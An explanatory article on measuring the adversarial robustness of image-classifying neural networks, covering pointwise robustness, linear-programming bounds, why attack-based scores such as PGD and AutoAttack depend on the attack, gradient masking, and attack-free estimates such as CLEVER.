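# Measuring the robustness of neural networks with linear programming, and whether an objective measure exists

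## What does it mean for a neural network to be robust, and what is a linear program?

The robustness of a neural network is the degree to which its output stays stable when its input changes. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reports a widely accepted definition that covers an AI system's performance under any circumstances. Within that definition, it distinguishes corruption robustness, which concerns accidental changes such as blur, rain or a distorted signal, from adversarial robustness, which concerns changes chosen to cause an error. Adversarial robustness is a narrower concept with a precise mathematical definition.

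Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, argued that the field had no objective measure of robustness, because researchers scored a network by attacking it and the score depended on the attack. They proposed measuring a distance instead and estimating it with linear programming, an optimisation technique that economists and engineers have used since the 1940s.

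### Scores, labels and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel, and returns one score per label. The label with the highest score is the classification. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so a network for MNIST turns 784 numbers into ten scores. The margin over another label is the winning score minus that label's score, and the classification changes when a margin falls below zero. Current work still uses margins. In *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026), an input passes if a proven lower limit on the margin is above zero.

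Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered that a very small change to an input can change the label a network assigns, and reported this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, classified correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a different label of their choosing. After changes that people could hardly notice, AlexNet labelled pictures of a school bus and a dog "ostrich". Over 64 images the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. They used the name "adversarial example" for an input that is close to a given input but to which the network assigns a different label.

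The direction of a change matters much more than its size. For one small MNIST network, changes tailored to each image, with an average size of 0.058, reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. With random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, the same network had an error rate of 0%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels and every weight has size 0.1. Changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the score by 0.001. If every pixel changes by 0.01, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the score moves by 0.784. In general the effect grows with the number of pixels, so invisible changes to the pixels of a high-resolution image can add up to a large change in the score. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and his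 co-authors argued that they behave enough like them for the same thing to happen.

The definition of an adversarial example compares the network's labels for two inputs, without reference to the correct label. It therefore depends on the assumption, which Szegedy and colleagues stated explicitly, that a tiny change does not normally alter what an image shows. This is hard to dispute for the smallest changes because, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, an 8-bit image file discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range.

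### Norms and the perturbation budget

Calling two images "close" or a change "tiny" requires a way to measure distance, and there are several. The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The choice of norm can determine which of two changes is larger. Brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 20 steps out of 255 is a change of size 20 in the L-infinity norm and 560 in the L2 norm. Brightening one pixel by 200 steps is a change of size 200 in both, so it is ten times larger than the first change in the L-infinity norm but much smaller in the L2 norm.

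The formula in Szegedy and his co-authors' 2013 paper minimises the L2 norm, although Bastani and colleagues later described the method as an L-infinity one. Bastani's own metrics use L-infinity. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), most programs that check robustness by proof also use L-infinity.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change considered, measured in a stated norm. The pixel scale must also be stated, since some authors count brightness from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1. Bastani and colleagues set ε = 20 on the first scale, which is 20/255, or about 0.078, on the second. Goodfellow and his co-authors went as far as 0.25 on MNIST, about 64 steps out of 255. They argued that MNIST digits are practically black and white, so people can still read them after a change of that size. The same change would degrade a photograph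 much more. In the sample adversarial examples that Bastani's group printed, the L-infinity change was 17 steps for an MNIST digit, and only 3 steps to turn an "automobile" into a "truck" in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

### Pointwise robustness

With a norm in hand the central definition is short. Take a network f and an input x₀. Bastani and colleagues call f (x₀, ε)-robust if every input within L-infinity distance ε of x₀ receives the same label as x₀. The pointwise robustness of f at x₀ is then

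ρ(f, x₀) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : f is not (x₀, ε)-robust },

where "inf" stands for the greatest lower bound of the set, in effect its smallest member. In words, ρ is the distance from x₀ to the nearest adversarial example. A small ρ is bad news.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) calls ρ the minimum adversarial distortion, and *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) calls it the "local robustness bound". Unlike ε, which a person chooses, ρ depends only on the network, the input and the norm. It is attractive as a measure because its definition does not involve any attack. Each value of ρ describes the network at only one input, so a score for the whole network has to combine values from many inputs. Bastani's group did this with two statistics, adversarial frequency and adversarial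 severity.

However, we can't find ρ just by inspecting a network, and the input space is far too large to search point by point. Szegedy and colleagues called the exact computation a hard problem and used an approximate optimiser instead. Improving on their method requires exploiting some structure in the problem.

### Why a ReLU network is piecewise linear

Many networks have that structure. They consist of layers of units. Each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs to get a number z, then applies the function max(0, z), called the rectified linear unit or ReLU. The ReLU is on and outputs z if z is positive; otherwise it is off and outputs 0.

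If the input changes so little that no ReLU switches on or off, every unit that is on outputs its weighted sum and every unit that is off outputs zero. Because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, the scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. When a ReLU switches, a different linear formula applies. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a linear region as a set of inputs on which every ReLU keeps its state. These regions cover the whole input space, and the network's output is continuous, with kinks where they meet.

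Each region of the patchwork is convex, which matters for measurement. Convex means that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A ReLU in the first layer is on at one side of a flat boundary and off at the other. Inside a region of the first layer, the second layer's boundaries are flat too, and so on through the network. Cutting a convex region along a flat boundary leaves convex pieces, so the regions that remain after all the cuts are convex.

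A network with N units has 2^N conceivable on-off patterns, and *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) gives 2^N as an upper limit on the number of regions. For a small network of 300 units, that limit is about 2 × 10^90. Real networks have far fewer regions, but checking the regions one at a time is still unlikely to be practical.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

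A made-up network with a single input x shows all of this at once. It has three hidden units,

h1 = max(0, x + 10)
h2 = max(0, −x − 1)
h3 = max(0, −x − 2)

and two labels, with the margin of the first label over the second given by

m = 13 − h1 − 4·h2 + h3.

The label changes when m falls to 0 or below. The input of interest is x = 0, where the margin is 3.

| x | h1 | h2 | h3 | margin m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
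| −3 | 7 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| −2.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −2 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The margin declines steadily to the right of x = 0 and reaches 0 at x = 3. To the left, it first rises to 4 at x = −1, where h2 switches on and the margin starts to drop steeply. The drop becomes slightly less steep at x = −2, where h3 switches on, and the margin reaches 0 at x = −2.5.

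The three units could form eight on-off patterns, but only four occur. The formula is m = 3 − x when x is above −1, m = 7 + 3x between −2 and −1, m = 5 + 2x between −10 and −2, and m = 15 + 3x below −10, where h1 is also off.

Since m runs straight between its kinks, it can only reach a low point at a kink or at the end of an interval. Between −2.5 and 3 the kinks lie at −2 and −1, where m is 1 and 4. So m is positive everywhere strictly between −2.5 and 3, the nearest adversarial example is x = −2.5, and ρ = 2.5 exactly. (With one input the L-infinity and L2 distances coincide, so the norm makes no difference here.)

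### Linear programs

A linear program, or LP, asks for the smallest value of a linear function when the variables must satisfy some linear equalities and inequalities. Suppose a baker needs at least 4 kilograms of flour. One mill charges 2 a kilogram and has 3 kilograms left; another charges 3 a kilogram and has plenty. With a and b for the kilograms from each mill, the problem is to

minimise 2a + 3b
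subject to a + b ≥ 4, a ≤ 3, a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0.

Plotted on a graph, the permitted pairs (a, b) fill an area with straight edges and two corners, at (0, 4) and (3, 1). The cost is 12 at the first corner and 9 at the second. The minimum is 9, reached by buying all the cheap flour and making up the rest with the other. When an LP like this one has a solution, there is always one at a corner. The permitted set is always convex, so a solver that can find no improvement nearby has found the true minimum. Szegedy's optimiser had no such guarantee, because a neural network's scores are not convex functions of the image. LP solvers routinely handle problems with many thousands of variables.

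An L-infinity distance does not look linear, since it involves absolute values and a maximum, but a linear program can minimise it using one extra variable, t. In the standard method, described in UCLA's *Lecture 2 Piecewise-linear optimization*, the program minimises t while keeping every coordinate change between −t and t. For any given change, the smallest t that satisfies these constraints is the largest absolute coordinate change, which is the L-infinity norm.

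Take an image with two pixels, and suppose that its label switches once 3r₁ + r₂ reaches 8, where r₁ and r₂ are the changes to the pixels. The distance to the nearest adversarial example is the solution of

minimise t
subject to −t ≤ r₁ ≤ t, −t ≤ r₂ ≤ t, 3r₁ + r₂ ≥ 8.

Neither change can exceed t, so 3r₁ + r₂ is at most 4t, and t must be at least 2. The change r₁ = r₂ = 2 achieves this minimum. Both pixels move by the full amount, even though the first has three times the influence, because changing the second pixel by up to t doesn't increase this norm. Minimizing the L2 norm would instead give changes of 2.4 and 0.8, but the problem would no longer be a linear program because that norm squares the changes. Keeping pixels between 0 and 255 only adds a few more linear inequalities.

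The same method works inside any one linear region of a ReLU network, where the region's boundaries and the condition for a change of label are linear. But the nearest adversarial example may lie in another region.

### Upper and lower bounds

Most methods estimate ρ rather than compute it exactly. Any adversarial example gives an upper bound on ρ. For example, one at distance 3 shows that ρ is at most 3. This bound can overstate the network's robustness, because a closer adversarial example may exist. A certificate, which is a proof that no adversarial example exists within ε of the input, gives a lower bound of ε, which can understate robustness. A search that finds no adversarial example gives neither bound, because it doesn't prove that none exists.

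On the example network, an attack that finds x = 3 establishes that ρ ≤ 3. A lower bound can be computed from the weights alone. When x moves by 1, each hidden unit changes by at most 1, so the margin changes by at most 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. The margin starts at 3, so x must move at least 0.5 before the margin reaches zero, which means ρ ≥ 0.5. This calculation requires no knowledge of the linear regions, but it allows for all three units pushing the margin the same way at once, which never happens in this network. Even with only three hidden units, the bound of 0.5 is a fifth of the true distance. Szegedy and his co-authors derived a bound of this type for real networks by multiplying together the sizes (norms) of the layers' weight matrices. Weng and colleagues tested it and found it usually too loose to be useful.

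## Why does a robustness score depend on the attack that was used?

Researchers usually measure robustness by picking a perturbation budget ε, attacking every image in a test set, and reporting the share of images that the network still classifies correctly, which they call robust accuracy. An image counts toward this score if the attack finds no adversarial example, but a failed attack gives no bound on pointwise robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with popularising the term robust accuracy, which they defined as accuracy under a fixed-step version of one particular attack. The attack is therefore part of the definition, and a different attack can give a different score for the same network.

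### The circular test

Bastani and colleagues objected to the way researchers used such scores to show that a network had improved. The typical procedure had four steps:

1. Take a network f and an algorithm A that finds adversarial examples, and run A on the training images.
2. Add the adversarial examples to the training set with their correct labels, and train a new network f′.
3. Run A again, this time on f′. It finds fewer adversarial examples than it found for f.
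4. Conclude that f′ is more robust than f.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the new network trained on exactly the kind of example that A produces and may have learned to handle little else. A different algorithm A′ may find as many adversarial examples for f′ as for f. Bastani's group described this as overfitting to A, by analogy with a network that memorises its training images and does badly on new ones.

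Bastani and colleagues found that several papers of the time had tested retrained networks with the same method that generated the training examples. Goodfellow and his co-authors had measured their improvement this way. Shaham and colleagues had tested only on adversarial examples from their own method, and had generated them for the original network instead of the retrained one. In Bastani's own experiment, an MNIST network retrained on one algorithm's examples looked more robust when tested with that algorithm, but hardly more robust when tested with the linear-programming search. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness*, a later short paper by Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues, repeated the argument with the example of a login system based on face recognition. The system's security team needs to know the risk from attackers in general, including those who don't use the algorithm it was tested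 with.

A little notation makes the problem clearer. Let R be the share of test images that the network classifies correctly both unchanged and after every possible change within ε. Let M_A be the share that it classifies correctly when unchanged and for which an adversarial example exists within ε, but A misses it. Robust accuracy under attack A is then

R_A = R + M_A.

We want to know R, which is 1 minus the adversarial error, but the experiment only measures the sum R + M_A. Since M_A can't be negative, the score can overstate robustness but never understate it. Retraining can raise the score by raising R, which is a real improvement, or by raising M_A, which only means that A now misses more. Comparing two networks by their scores is also unreliable, because A may miss far more on one than on the other.

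### How a gradient search misses

Most attacks follow the gradient of a loss, a number that rises as the network's score for the correct label falls relative to its scores for the other labels. The gradient gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss changes when that pixel changes. The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow's 2014 paper, takes one step, moving every pixel up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss.

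Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps from a random starting point within ε of the image. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give a general formula, which for the L-infinity norm becomes

x_(i+1) = clip( x_i + α · sign(∇L(x_i)) ).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss and α is the step size. The clip function moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range.

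Both methods can fail on the small network from the previous section. Its adversarial example nearest to x = 0 is at −2.5, beyond a peak in the margin at −1. With ε = 2.6, an attack may search from −2.6 to 2.6, but only the points from −2.6 to −2.5 are adversarial.

At x = 0 the margin decreases as x increases, so a single signed-gradient step goes to x = 2.6. The margin there is still 0.4, so the attack fails. An attack that takes more steps from x = 0 also ends at x = 2.6 and fails.

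Starting PGD from a random point helps. Given enough steps, PGD succeeds from any start to the left of −1 by moving down the left-hand slope to −2.6, but from any start to the right of −1 it ends at 2.6 and fails. The starts that fail cover a length of 3.6 out of a total of 5.2, so a uniformly random start fails with probability 9/13, about 69%. Ten independent starts all fail with probability (9/13)^10, about 2.5%.

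Now imagine a large test set in which every input has a margin like this one. The true robust accuracy is zero, but the score on paper would be very different:

| Attack at ε = 2.6 | Expected robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One signed-gradient step | 100% |
| PGD, 1 random start | 69% |
| PGD, 2 random starts | 48% |
| PGD, 5 random starts | 16% |
| PGD, 10 random starts | 2.5% |
| True value | 0% |

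The network is the same in every row. The researcher chooses the number of restarts, often based on how much computing time is available.

Differences of this size also occur on real networks. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked Inception v3, an undefended network that classifies ordinary photographs, and tried to make it output a label chosen at random. A single signed-gradient step succeeded for 2% of images, however large they allowed the step to be, while many small steps succeeded for 99%. On the MNIST network that Bastani's group measured, a signed-gradient step of 20 brightness levels found an adversarial example for one test image in 10,000, while the group's own search found one for about 700 in 10,000.

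In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, and added random noise of equal strength to every unit in one layer. At ε = 0.16, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, these networks averaged 59% accuracy under Square, an attack that uses no gradients, 35% under a single gradient step and 9% under PGD. AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size, lowered accuracy to 4%, which is still only an upper limit on the networks' worst-case accuracy.

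### Gradient masking

In these examples, a better search solves the problem. Restarts help much less when the gradient carries no information, a condition called gradient masking.

Suppose the small network first rounds its input to the nearest tenth. The margin now changes in jumps and is flat in between, so the gradient is zero at almost every point and PGD stays where it starts. It succeeds only if it starts on an adversarial example, which has a probability of about 3%. The miss rate for a single start rises from 69% to 97%, and ten starts all miss about three times out of four. Rounding has made the network slightly less robust, lowering ρ from 2.5 to 2.45 because inputs just below −2.45 now round to −2.5, but this test makes it look like an excellent defence.

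Defensive distillation, a well-known defence, worked in much this way, although its designers did not intend it to. Papernot and colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The method divides a classifier's scores by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax, the final step that turns the scores into probabilities. It trains one network at a high temperature, uses that network's output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same shape at the same temperature, and then runs the second network at a temperature of 1.

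Defensive distillation looked very effective at first. On one network, the average share of the input an attacker had to change rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. On MNIST, the original attack's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 0.5% at T = 100. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method. The 2015 paper had cited distillation's ability to shrink gradients, by factors of up to 10^30, as an advantage.

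The attacks failed because the gradients were tiny. In the same month as Papernot and McDaniel's report, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, scaled the scores back down before the softmax, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images. Their longer paper introduced three new attacks that succeeded on every image they tried. It also explained why the earlier attacks had failed. A network distilled at T = 100 produces scores roughly 100 times larger than normal. At T = 1, the softmax then turns these scores into probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero.

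Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had only marginal value. Their CIFAR-10 figures make this less certain, since the average L2 change their attack needed rose from 0.33 to 0.60 with distillation. But these distances are upper bounds too, so part of the increase may only mean that the attack works less well on distilled networks. They also couldn't explain why the fast gradient sign method still failed after they had corrected the scaling.

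### Seven defences out of nine

Other defences had the same problem as distillation. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network but offered no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, under the conditions that each defence's designers had set.

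They grouped the causes into three kinds. Some defences contain steps, such as rounding, that make the gradient zero or wrong. Others add randomness, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the network's behaviour on the next. The rest run the input through a very long computation, which makes the gradient extremely small or extremely large.

An attacker can counter each of these. For steps like rounding, the attacker runs the network normally but computes the gradient as if the step were a smooth function. On the rounding version of the small network, this means ignoring the rounding when choosing which way to move, and PGD's success rate returns to about 31% per start. For randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. For long computations, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the computation.

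The table gives four of the results, all for L-infinity changes of at most 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which "cleans" images first (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet photographs) | 32.8% | 0% |

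The second row is a close example of Bastani's circle. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Ordinary gradient steps don't work on such inputs, so the designers built a special attack, trained the network on its examples and then tested the network with the same attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% score with that attack but got 30% with their own. A network with adversarial training but no encoding scored 47% under their attacks, so the encoding had made the network considerably less robust while raising its score on the designers' test.

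In the original evaluation, the attack with full access to the network left accuracy at 80%, but adversarial examples made for a different network reduced it to 67%. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the full-access attack must have been missing adversarial examples.

Athalye's group lists this among five signs of masked gradients. The other four are that single-step attacks beat multi-step ones, that an attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds on fewer than 100% of images, that random sampling finds adversarial examples the gradient attack misses, and that increasing ε doesn't raise the success rate. The small network shows the sampling sign even before the rounding. A hundred random points between −2.6 and 2.6 include an adversarial example with probability 86%, whereas the signed-gradient step never finds one. Random sampling is a far weaker test on an image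 with hundreds of pixels. Athalye's group warned that the signs may not cover every case of masking.

Two of the nine defences survived, including the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, which trains on PGD examples. Athalye's attacks couldn't bring its accuracy below what its designers had claimed, so an attack-based score isn't always far from the truth. But readers can't tell a sound score from an inflated one when it is published. Even for adversarially trained networks, exact solvers have since found adversarial examples that PGD missed.

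### Attacks made to measure

Researchers responded by demanding better attacks. An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of new defences evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

Tramèr's group then tested whether the evaluations had become reliable. They picked thirteen defences from recent editions of three leading conferences and defeated all thirteen, reducing most of them to the accuracy of an undefended network. The sample was not random, since the group chose defences that illustrated different ideas, but they chose them before knowing the outcome and reported every case. The designers of twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth never replied.

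The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had used a loss that could be maximised without changing the label, so even a perfect optimiser could fail. Several had combined their defence with adversarial training and ended up with less robustness than adversarial training gives alone, because the attack they trained on was too weak.

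Tramèr's group concluded that no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences and that adaptive attacks can't be automated. I think this is the most serious difficulty for attack-based measurement, because it makes the score depend on the skill and effort of whoever runs the test. Defences for language models have also often withstood known attacks and then failed against attacks designed for them.

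### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A different response accepts that the test will be imperfect and tries to make it the same for everyone. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with settings that the user doesn't have to choose:

- a version of PGD that adapts its own step size and uses the standard loss;
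- the same search with a loss based on ratios of score differences, which stays the same if all scores grow a hundredfold, as they do under distillation;
- FAB, which looks for the nearest adversarial example instead of the worst one within ε;
- Square, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This matters because two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different images. If each succeeds on 40% of images, with no overlap, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they give 20%.

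According to the review *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended networks and got a lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

AutoAttack can also reveal overfitting that a weaker test would miss. A network trained on a single-step attack may withstand only single-step attacks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) includes results for R-FGSM, a fast training method that uses single-step adversarial examples with a random start. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with R-FGSM kept 43% accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and 0% with a limit of 12/255.

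*RobustBench* (2020) built a public leaderboard on AutoAttack. By 2022 the leaderboard covered more than 120 defended networks, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Both are still in general use. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as its standard tool.

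Standardisation stops designers from choosing a weak attack or too few restarts, and it ensures that every network on the leaderboard is tested in the same way. But AutoAttack is still a search, so any adversarial examples it misses inflate the score. Designers can also adjust a defence until AutoAttack fails, in which case AutoAttack plays the role of A in Bastani's argument. The leaderboard therefore lists both each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved.

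Disputes over individual scores have continued. *Auto-ART* reports that Li and colleagues showed that TRADES, a well-established training method, can mask gradients under certain settings. It also reports that Kassis and colleagues challenged defences that use a generative model to "purify" an image before classifying it. Faulty gradients and tests with only one random purification per image had raised these defences' scores. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found problems in the attacks themselves, including unverified code and unequal computing budgets, and built a benchmark that ranks attack implementations.

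Careful researchers now run extra checks on their evaluations. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which asks for adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks and evidence that each attack ran long enough to converge. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) proposes a defence and shows that attacks on it improve with more steps and a larger budget, as they should when gradients are informative. Such checks can expose a bad evaluation, but they can't prove that no adversarial examples remain.

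### Scores that use no attack

Another way out of the circle is to estimate robustness without attacking at all. The best-known attempt is CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which Weng and colleagues presented in 2018. It starts from a simple fact. If the margin at an input is m, and the margin's slope is nowhere steeper than L within distance R of that input, then

ρ ≥ min( m / L, R ).

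On the small network with R = 2.6, the steepest slope is 3 and the margin is 3, so ρ is at least 1. This bound holds, since the true value is 2.5.

L is unknown for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it. It measures the slope at many random points near the input, takes the largest value in each batch, and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest slope anywhere in the neighbourhood. The result doesn't depend on any attack, but it is only an estimate of a lower bound, with no proof that it is one. On the small network, there is a 2.5% chance that ten random points all fall to the right of −1. When that happens, the steepest slope among them is 1 and the estimated lower bound is 2.6, which is above the true ρ.

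Goodfellow objected in 2018 that an estimated lower bound is not a guarantee, and that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate robustness, just as it does with attacks. In the rounding network, for example, the slope is zero at practically every sampled point, so CLEVER gives 2.6, the largest value it can give here, although there is an adversarial example at a distance just over 2.45.

Later that year, Weng and colleagues responded with an extension that computes slopes through a smooth approximation of the step that hides the gradient, as Athalye's group did in their attacks. The evaluator has to identify that step and find a suitable replacement, which brings back the judgement that an attack-free score was supposed to make unnecessary. CLEVER's inequality does assume a margin without jumps, so the rounding network falls outside its scope. But sampling can still miss a steep slope on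 a network that meets this assumption.

More recent attack-free scores have a weaker basis. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, measure how much the outputs of a network's units change when random noise disturbs the input, and treat a smaller change as a sign of robustness. Their score ranked three networks in the same order as PGD on each of two image collections. On CIFAR-10, however, the two robust networks had accuracies of 47.19% and 47.32% under PGD, too close for their order to mean much. The check also depends on an attack, since it takes PGD's ranking as correct. Random noise is also a doubtful guide to the worst case, since it did little harm to the MNIST network that Szegedy's group attacked.

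### Four meanings of "objective"

People who ask for an objective measure of robustness may want any of four properties, and a measure can have one without the others.

- Independence from the method: the value doesn't depend on which attack the tester ran or which examples the network trained on. This is what Bastani and colleagues chiefly wanted. Pointwise robustness has the property by definition, but an estimate of it may not.
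- Exactness: the value is exactly right, or proven bounds enclose it from above and below. An attack supplies only the upper bound. CLEVER supplies neither, although it does not rely on an attack.
- Independence from the measurer's choices: the value doesn't depend on someone's decision about the norm, the budget ε or the statistic that combines many inputs into one score. Wang and colleagues call for standard procedures or benchmarks to allow fair comparisons. A shared convention does make scores comparable, but another convention might rank the same networks differently.
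- Relevance: the value reflects what matters when people use the network. An exact distance in pixel brightness could still be a poor guide to whether a face-recognition login will resist someone wearing a disguise.

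## Which quantity should a robustness measure report?

Even if we knew the exact pointwise robustness ρ of every image in a test set, two reasonable ways of combining the values could rank two networks in opposite orders.

### Adversarial frequency and adversarial severity

Both of the statistics that Bastani and colleagues proposed depend on the perturbation budget ε. For an input x drawn at random from the inputs the network will meet,

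φ(f, ε) = Pr[ ρ(f, x) ≤ ε ]
μ(f, ε) = E[ ρ(f, x) | ρ(f, x) ≤ ε ].

The adversarial frequency φ is the probability that an input has an adversarial example within ε. The adversarial severity μ is the average distance to the nearest adversarial example, only over inputs that have one within ε. A smaller severity is worse, so the name is easy to misread.

Both can be estimated from a sample, in practice the test set. If k of n test inputs have ρ ≤ ε, the estimated frequency is k/n, and the estimated severity is the mean of ρ over those k inputs.

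Here are made-up values of ρ for ten inputs, in brightness steps out of 255, before and after retraining that moves each input's nearest adversarial example 4 steps farther away.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ before | 3 | 6 | 10 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 24 | 28 | 33 | 41 |
| ρ after | 7 | 10 | 14 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 28 | 32 | 37 | 45 |

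With ε = 20, six inputs count before retraining, so the frequency is 60% and the severity is 73/6, about 12.2. After retraining, three inputs count, so the frequency is 30% and the severity is 31/3, about 10.3. The severity has got worse even though every input has become more robust. Inputs 4, 5 and 6 were just under the threshold before retraining and raised the average. They are now past 20, so the average includes only the three most fragile inputs.

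The same thing happened to a real network. Bastani's group fine-tuned their MNIST network on adversarial examples from their own search. After two rounds, the estimated frequency had fallen from 7.15% to 5.03% and the severity from 12.4 steps to 11.7. In a test set of 10,000 images, that means 503 fragile images instead of 715. If those 503 kept their old distances, the 212 that were no longer fragile had an average ρ of about 14, above the original average of 12.4.

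Bastani and colleagues ranked frequency first because a network with a low frequency is robust most of the time, whatever happens on the few remaining inputs. Frequency also corresponds to the accuracy on adversarial examples that earlier papers had reported. They used severity to distinguish networks with similar frequencies. For example, fine-tuning their CIFAR-10 network barely changed the frequency, from 61.5% to 59.6%, but improved the severity from 2.82 steps to 3.88.

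The two numbers can be combined into a measure that is more reliable than severity alone. An input's shortfall is ε − ρ if its ρ is below ε, and zero otherwise. The average shortfall over all inputs is φ · (ε − μ), which can't rise when every ρ grows. In the ten-input example, it falls from 4.7 steps to 2.9. Bastani's group didn't report this quantity, but their published figures for the MNIST network imply that it fell from 0.54 to 0.42.

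The linear-programming estimate can only overstate ρ, so the estimated frequency can only be too low. The estimated severity can be too high or too low, because overstating a distance raises the average if the estimate stays under ε, but may lower the average if the estimate exceeds ε and is therefore excluded.

### The network's own label or the true label

Pointwise robustness doesn't depend on the correct label, so a network that outputs "3" for every input has no adversarial examples. Its ρ is infinite at every input and its adversarial frequency is zero for every ε, even though it misclassifies 90% of a test set with equal numbers of each of the ten digits.

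*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives both definitions. Its "margin loss" uses the network's own label and is the same as the adversarial frequency. Its "adversarial loss" is the adversarial error, the share of inputs for which some input within ε, possibly the original itself, gets a label other than the original's true label. At ε = 0 the adversarial frequency is zero, whereas the adversarial error equals the ordinary error rate.

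The two are closer than they look. An input that the network classifies correctly counts toward both or toward neither. An input that it misclassifies always counts toward the adversarial error, and counts toward the frequency as well if its ρ is at most ε. So

adversarial error = φ(f, ε) + (share of inputs misclassified with ρ > ε),

and the difference consists entirely of stable mistakes. It can never exceed the ordinary error rate. Bastani's original MNIST network was 99.08% accurate, so on the group's own estimates of ρ its adversarial error at ε = 20 lies between 7.15% and 8.07%.

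In practice, few mistakes seem to be very stable. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports proven lower bounds on ρ for several small networks. On one MNIST network with three layers of 30 units, the bound averaged 0.0227 for correctly classified images and 0.0056 for misclassified ones. Each average covers only ten images, but the average was lower for misclassified images on every network in the paper. At a budget well above such distances, the two definitions should give nearly the same number.

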